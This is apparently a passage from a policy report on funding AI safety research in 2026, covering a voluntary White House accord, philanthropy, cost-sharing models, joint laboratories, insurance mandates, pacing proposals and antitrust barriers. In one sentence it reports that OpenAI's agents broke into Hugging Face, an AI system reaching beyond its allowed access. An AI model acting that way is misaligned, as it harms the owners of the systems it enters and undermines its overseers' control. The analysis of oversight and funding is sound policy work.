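The most prominent American response to the year's incidents cost the government almost nothing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

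| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three and make sure that problems are fixed |

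The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called it only "a start", according to Basu. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

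None of the terms Mascellino reports provides money for research. The accord is about applying safety methods, and the companies must pay for the controls themselves. It could still help research indirectly. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring doesn't work, the company has a reason to pay for something better, and outside evaluators may gain more customers. But no government has promised to pay for the discovery of new methods, and no Chinese company signed.

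All six companies are supposed to bear similar costs, so none should fall behind the others by complying. The waiting and racing models support this kind of arrangement, but this one covers only American companies and has no penalties for cheating. Gan also doubts that its audits would slow the race.

### Companies and donors as providers

Wulfsohn's argument is about states, but companies and donors have paid for much of this research. The companies have their own safety teams, and some also give money to outsiders. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is a fifth of the fund, but only about 0.025% of the $30 billion the company was trying to raise.

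OpenAI and Anthropic have each offered more, up to £100 million, to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. According to EconoTimes, the offers consist of computing power, credits for using their models, access and technical support, not cash. Such credits can be valuable to researchers, but they cost a company less than their listed price if it has spare capacity, and they may make the lab a loyal customer. The support is also for defence against disease rather than for alignment research.

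Companies' internal spending on safety is hard to measure, even in principle. A team that improves RLHF makes a model both safer and more useful, so a company could count all of the team's salaries as safety spending, or none of them. A large reported safety budget might include a lot of ordinary product work, as Ren and colleagues' account of safetywashing suggests.

Private donors have less reason to blur this line, and a single grant can be as large as a national programme. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that people can't fully trust. The grant is about as large as the Alignment Project's £27 million, which 16 funders put together for 60 projects, and more than three times what Congress allowed CAISI for 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting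 on the AI IPOs*, reports that OpenAI turned to Redwood for help after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

A donor paid to build up a group of experts, and OpenAI, a company worth more than a trillion dollars, could then call on them when its own systems went wrong. An investigator who doesn't rely on a company for most of its income can criticise that company more freely, which is an advantage of this arrangement even if it might look like free riding by OpenAI.

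This makes it doubtful that the most motivated actor has been a state. Among states that openly fund safety work, Britain is a strong candidate for the most motivated, especially after the October announcement. But one foundation can match a government-led coalition in pure research grants, and the companies probably employ more safety researchers than either. The theory of best-shot goods can include foundations and companies as players, but it assumes that each player pays only for its own benefit. That assumption fits the companies better than a foundation, which gets very little of the benefit.

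Donors may give more in future. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That forecast covers all causes. If 1 percent went to technical safety research, the field would receive $400 million a year, about five times the British institute's core budget.

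That money would rise and fall with the value of AI companies, so Stan argues that independent scrutiny of these companies is coming to depend on their share prices. If investors lost interest because AI had stopped improving, safety researchers would have less money but also less urgent work. A fall in share prices caused by a serious accident or a government order to slow down would be much worse, because researchers would lose funding just as they gained the time they needed.

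Donations would probably be largest during a boom, when AI companies were moving fastest and researchers had the least time to use the money. Donors who still owned AI shares would also lose money if the researchers they funded found a danger that delayed a product. Many would accept that loss, but their position still differs from that of a ministry that pays its researchers out of taxes.

The timetable is also uncertain. Basu reports that OpenAI has postponed its public sale of shares until it can "make confident safety decisions". If the company means this, a safety problem is delaying the sale, and with it some of the money that might help solve such problems.

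### How well the record fits the four views

Britain is the best evidence for the hopeful view. It set up the UK AI Security Institute and paid for research in eight countries, though no treaty required it to. No British-owned company is among the leading AI developers, so Wulfsohn's condition comes closer to holding there than in the United States. Britain also gains some influence over countries that have a leading developer, because the institute has priority access to leading models and has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

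Whether Britain's attempt is "substantial" is a matter of judgement. More than a hundred technical experts can do serious work, but the core budget is only about 8 percent of the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley want the United States to spend on AI safety and governance.

The theory did not predict that Britain would be the one to pay. Varian expects the party with the highest value relative to its costs to do all the work, and the United States has more people to protect, a far larger economy and most of the leading companies. In Cornes and Hartley's example, a poorer party can be the sole provider, but not when the income gap is this wide. If the two countries differed only in how much they stood to gain, the theory would predict that the United States pays most of the bill.

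ARIA cancelled the award because it expected companies to supply greater capability, which they already had every reason to produce. Rather than simply waiting for them, the agency moved its effort to tools that it thought they would not build. Hirshleifer's analysis recommends this for a best-shot good. It would be a mistake to assume that safety methods will also arrive by default.

Other evidence fits the waiting view poorly. The Alignment Project grew from £15 million to over £27 million as more funders joined, whereas free riders would have kept their money once Britain had paid. OpenAI's vice president of research, Mia Glaese, said in the UK government announcement that independent teams needed to test different approaches. That is a reason to contribute even when someone else already has, and it describes safety research better than the pure best-shot model does. The American administration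 also asked for more money for CAISI when the budget of Britain's institute was already several times the size of CAISI's, which a government hoping to rely on Britain's spending would be unlikely to do.

Officials' statements support the race view more than their spending does. As the view predicts, American officials talk most about winning, and the United States gives its institute less money than Britain gives its own. Yet an extra $100 million a year for research would hardly slow American companies that raise tens of billions, so fear of losing the race is a poor reason to refuse it. The race may instead affect funding through politics. If officials come to equate safety with delay, they may be reluctant to fund even research that would delay nothing.

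The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that there is a race worth winning. They argue that AI has no finish line and that discoveries spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. If Arbel and Tokson are right, a country that slowed down for safety would give up less than Hegseth fears. But states act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief in a race could reduce safety effort just as much as a real race would.

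Companies that say they believe in the shared danger are still developing the technology. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus describes a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Fudenberg and Koh's model and Tan's model both allow for developers that race while fearing the result. Both also predict heavy investment in capability, so we can't tell from spending figures which model is right.

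### What states would have spent without a race

Wulfsohn predicted a substantial attempt at AI safety if governments led AI development and were not racing. Neither condition holds today, so low American spending does not refute the prediction. Testing it would require knowing what the same governments would have spent under those conditions.

Comparing Britain with the United States is the nearest thing to an experiment, but it is a poor one because the two countries differ in their politics, the size of their AI companies and how their ministries classify spending. If Britain had owned the leading laboratory, its ministers might have funded the institute just as generously, or they might have taken a position like Hegseth's.

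NASA waited years for serious money for its work on asteroids, even though it had clear instructions from Congress and no rival to fear. This suggests that the absence of a race is not enough to secure funding. A government may neglect AI safety research for the same reasons, such as a lack of public interest or of a powerful agency that wants the money. If so, it would be wrong to blame the race for a shortfall that would exist anyway.

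Without the AI race, there would have been more time for safety research, but funders might have spent less on it. Rapid progress produced the models whose failures alarmed governments in 2026, and the United States justifies CAISI's larger budget by citing the need to compete.

The figures may also overstate spending, because announced money isn't always spent. In 2025–26, for example, ARIA spent £152.3 million of the £183.9 million that Parliament allowed it for all its programmes, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026). DSIT describes its plans as a guide and says that it will move money between programmes as they succeed or fail. Armies and intelligence agencies may pay for safety research in secret, in which case the totals are too low, but other countries can't use the results.

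## Ways of paying for safety research between rivals

Rival states may wait for one another to pay for safety research, or pay for less of it than the world needs. Even if they fund it, whoever has the results may keep them secret, developers may not apply them, and the race may end before the researchers finish. Each of the main proposals addresses only some of these problems.

### One country pays and publishes

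The simplest arrangement is a national programme that requires grant recipients to publish their results, so the government funding it can't keep them to itself. One government can start such a programme without a treaty or its rivals' consent, and once it does, states are no longer waiting for each other to pay.

A national programme is still likely to be too small. In the earlier example where each extra billion dollars of research adds less value than the one before, A bought $9 billion of research, but $25 billion would have been best for the three states together. Foreign developers may also ignore what A publishes. To encourage adoption, A could spend part of its budget making methods cheaper and adapting them to foreign models, though this wouldn't slow anyone down.

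### Splitting the bill

Cost sharing can pay for research that no state would fund alone. Suppose a programme costs 70 billion dollars and would bring A, B and C gains of 60, 30 and 10 billion. If each pays 70 percent of what it gains, all three come out ahead:

| State | Gain | Share of the cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| B | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 3 |

C has the weakest reason to sign. A and B would gain 90 billion between them, so they would still want the programme without C, and C would get its 10 billion benefit without paying. If B dropped out instead, A and C would only break even, and if A dropped out, the programme would collapse. The states could agree that nobody pays unless all three sign, but C might not believe that A and B would give up a programme they wanted.

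The states can also use cost sharing to expand a programme that A would have paid for anyway. If A pays 60 percent of every bill, B 30 percent and C 10 percent, all three want the efficient 25 billion of research instead of A's 9 billion. But B would net 7.5 billion from this deal and 9 billion from letting A pay for the smaller programme alone. C would also gain more by free riding. Because both expect A to pay anyway, A is in a weak bargaining position and has to offer better terms. It could pay 18 billion itself and ask for 5.5 billion from B and 1.5 billion from C, which would leave all three better off than if A paid for the smaller programme alone.

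Rivalry makes the bargain harder. In the earlier example of the programme that costs 70 billion, suppose that A and B each count every billion the other nets as a loss of k billion to themselves. B nets 9 billion and A nets 18 billion, so B prefers no programme if k is above 0.5. If A instead pays 46.5 billion and B pays 16.5 billion, each nets 13.5 billion, and both want the programme as long as k is below 1. Rivals may therefore need to divide the net gains equally, though A's voters might object to A paying 78 percent of what it gains while B pays only 55 percent.

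If k is 1 or more, no division of the cost can satisfy both states. But a k of 1 means that a state would give up a billion dollars' worth of its own safety to deprive its rival of the same amount. Governments may well think this way about missiles. It would be stranger to think this way about research that keeps a rival's AI from killing people everywhere, unless the research also makes that AI more capable.

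Cost sharing is a way to keep states from waiting for each other to fund safety research and from funding too little of it. The contract can require them to publish the results, but they still have to get developers to use the research, and the agreement doesn't give the states more time.

### A joint laboratory

States could go further and run the research together. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an "AI Safety Project" like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. It would bring leading researchers and engineers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models, possibly alongside the companies' own safety work.

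A common budget is easier to check than a promise to spend money at home, because a government can't meet its share by relabelling old programmes. A joint laboratory can also avoid needless duplication and pay for experiments too large for one university. But Ho and colleagues see two serious difficulties. The laboratory might not get good enough access to companies' models, and drawing safety researchers away from those companies might not be worthwhile. Researchers who leave to look for better safety methods can no longer help the companies apply existing ones.

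Several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would have to open their models to such a project and might lose staff to it, but their doubts still seem reasonable. They also rate safety research as only "maybe" helping to ensure safe development and don't expect it to help manage geopolitical risks.

The international fusion project ITER is a mixed precedent. Its members include the United States, China and Russia, so rivals can build something expensive together. But it is years behind schedule, and such a delay would be a much bigger problem for research with a deadline.

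In 2023, Ho and colleagues thought a planned British taskforce might grow into an international research effort. That taskforce became the AI Security Institute, whose Alignment Project is probably the closest to what they proposed. But the project pays scattered teams instead of running a laboratory, and the governments known to contribute are close allies.

A project that included the United States and China looks unlikely for now. President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with President Xi (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help in an emergency but wouldn't fund research. Allies could start a laboratory without China and publish its findings. They could also invite Chinese scientists to work on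 verification, one of the easier subjects for rivals to share.

### Subsidies for companies

A government can also make safety work cheaper for companies through grants, tax credits or free computing power. A subsidy can help because a company doesn't collect the full value of making its model safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Extra safety training by the supplier benefits every agency, but the supplier gets only the share of that benefit it can negotiate in fees.

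Suppose extra training costs the supplier 20 million dollars and is worth 10 million to each of three agencies. If the supplier can collect only half of that 30 million, it loses 5 million by doing the training, so it won't do it without a subsidy of slightly more than that. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard also raises investment, though a strict one could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, for which the gap between the training's value and what the supplier can collect should be even wider.

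Subsidies can easily go to safety work that companies would have done anyway. If a company already spends 100 million on safety and a 20 percent subsidy raises this to 110 million, the government pays 22 million for 10 million of extra work. The government could subsidise only spending above the previous year's level, but companies would then have an even stronger reason to relabel product development as safety. Computing power is easier to direct, because a public data centre can reserve its chips for approved experiments and admit researchers from outside the companies.

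Making computing power cheaper for everyone can increase risk. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance. When the competitors are alike, more expensive computing power improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. They also found that a government can reduce the probability of disaster to any level it chooses by giving a single competitor a large enough subsidy. This would be dangerous between rival states, because the other state would see a huge subsidy to a national champion as a bid to win the race.

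### Making insurers pay

Another proposal would give one private body a financial interest in every developer's safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that governments require the main AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies often exclude. Ideally, a single specialised insurer, perhaps a mutual owned by the developers, would cover them all. The rules would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer.

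Suppose a research project costs 12 million dollars and would lower the expected damages of each of three developers by 5 million. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covers all three would save 15 million and so gain by funding it. The insurer can then make the new method a condition of cover. Insurance can therefore address both undersupply and non-adoption, which few of the other proposals do. A single insurer also doesn't have to compete for dangerous customers by charging them too little.

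The insurer's interest in safety stops at the policy limit. If the policy pays at most 10 billion dollars and a catastrophe would do a trillion dollars of damage, research that lowers the chance of that catastrophe by one in a thousand is worth a billion dollars to society but only 10 million to the insurer. A policy against extinction would never pay out, because nobody would be left to claim. Insurance can also make developers careless, since somebody else pays for their accidents, so the scheme works only if the insurer's inspections more than offset that carelessness. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI insurance company, though the company didn't fund the research.

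Insurance helps less between rival states. An American insurance mandate would not bind a Chinese developer, and the premium would slow an American developer only if it were large compared with the gain from winning.

Prizes and purchase commitments look attractive for a similar reason, because the government pays only for success. But somebody has to judge success, and Wang and colleagues found that a useless program can outscore real models on a safety benchmark. A prize for a high score would attract many such programs. Prizes make more sense for a narrow task that judges can check, such as building a device that measures how a data centre uses its chips without revealing anything else.

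### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies asked for help with a different problem, the speed of development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that AI may soon automate AI research and so improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace. They named no sum, and "support" could mean diplomacy as well as funding.

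The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the statement is good evidence of what senior people in the industry want, but it wasn't a protest against their employers.

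Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle.
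3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei expects the developers to do the research themselves, and none of these steps is a public research budget. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and wants companies to train models more slowly. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people in charge. He still opposes a complete pause and wants to keep the controls on chip exports to China.

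Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably in September. Critics replied that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits.

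How far a limit protects today's leaders depends on the kind of limit. If every company may improve its models by only a certain amount each year, companies that are behind stay behind, and the leaders are safe from competition. If the limit applies only to the most capable models, the other companies can keep going at full speed until they catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits while the follower races, which is nearly the opposite of protecting an incumbent. A small company could still suffer if it had to pay for the same audits as a large one. Asking the leaders which kind of limit they would accept could test their sincerity.

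### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American competition law may forbid companies from making such an agreement without the government's involvement. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal "per se", condemning it without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a coordinated pause closely resembles an agreement to restrict output.

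Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Form of the scheme | How companies pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | Each signs its own contract with an auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Moderate |
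| Formal agreement | All commit to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se |

The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Arguing that the agreement is for safety may not help. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public, the Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American competition law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

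On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to each company choosing independently to slow down. Much of their case relies on the chief executives' public replies to Amodei, so they will have to persuade the court that public support amounts to an agreement.

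Amodei had anticipated the problem and, according to Huamani, wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had already tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill that would protect legitimate joint work on AI security.

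Officials who enforce antitrust law have shown the companies little sympathy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

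In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of independent competition specialists largely opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One panellist recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. The Justice Department could, for example, review a proposed agreement in advance and tell the companies whether it would object. Such a review would not stop private lawsuits, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general could also sue.

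Antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle to joint research than to a joint slowdown. Companies that pay into a common fund and publish the results don't have to limit what anyone sells, so a court should judge the fund by the rule of reason. For a slowdown, Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that orders every developer to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Amodei's November proposals move toward such a law. An American law still wouldn't cover Chinese developers, and Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

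### Money or time

More money can make up for a shortage of time, but at a rising price. Suppose that researchers would need six years to find and test a safety method on today's budget, and that they work twice as fast if the budget quadruples. The cost of finishing then depends on when somebody builds a system that needs the method:

| Years until the method is needed | Yearly budget, as a multiple of today's | Total cost, in years of today's budget |
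|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 |

Halving the time available doubles the total cost, and some deadlines are too short to meet on any budget. For example, if the research includes four six-month experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before, it will take at least two years. If only one year is left, the research can't be finished in time unless the deadline is postponed.

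A government that negotiated a slowdown would waste much of it, though, unless it also hired safety researchers. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He considers today's models a "gold mine" for this work. If he is right, a year of delay is worth more now than it was in 2023, provided that enough researchers are ready to use it.

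Extra funding is most likely to be enough when several years remain and the resulting method costs developers little to apply. It would also help if governments could order the few developers who matter to use the method. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress can even end a race between selfish firms if danger rises steeply enough beyond the safety threshold.

Funding safety research is a poor substitute for a shared limit on development speed when the race is short, the safety tax is high and each developer expects the others to continue. In Gan's model, a much larger safety budget reduced the risk far less than a common speed limit did. A government that believes it is in such a race should still fund the research, but it should put at least as much effort into securing a limit.

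Governments have to spend some of the money before they agree on any limit, because rivals can't agree to slow down until they can check one another's progress. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the tools for doing this don't yet exist. In the table, moving the deadline from one year to two saves 18 times today's annual budget. For a government that would otherwise pay for the crash programme, spending one year's budget on verification would be worthwhile if it had more than a one in 18 chance of making that extra year possible.
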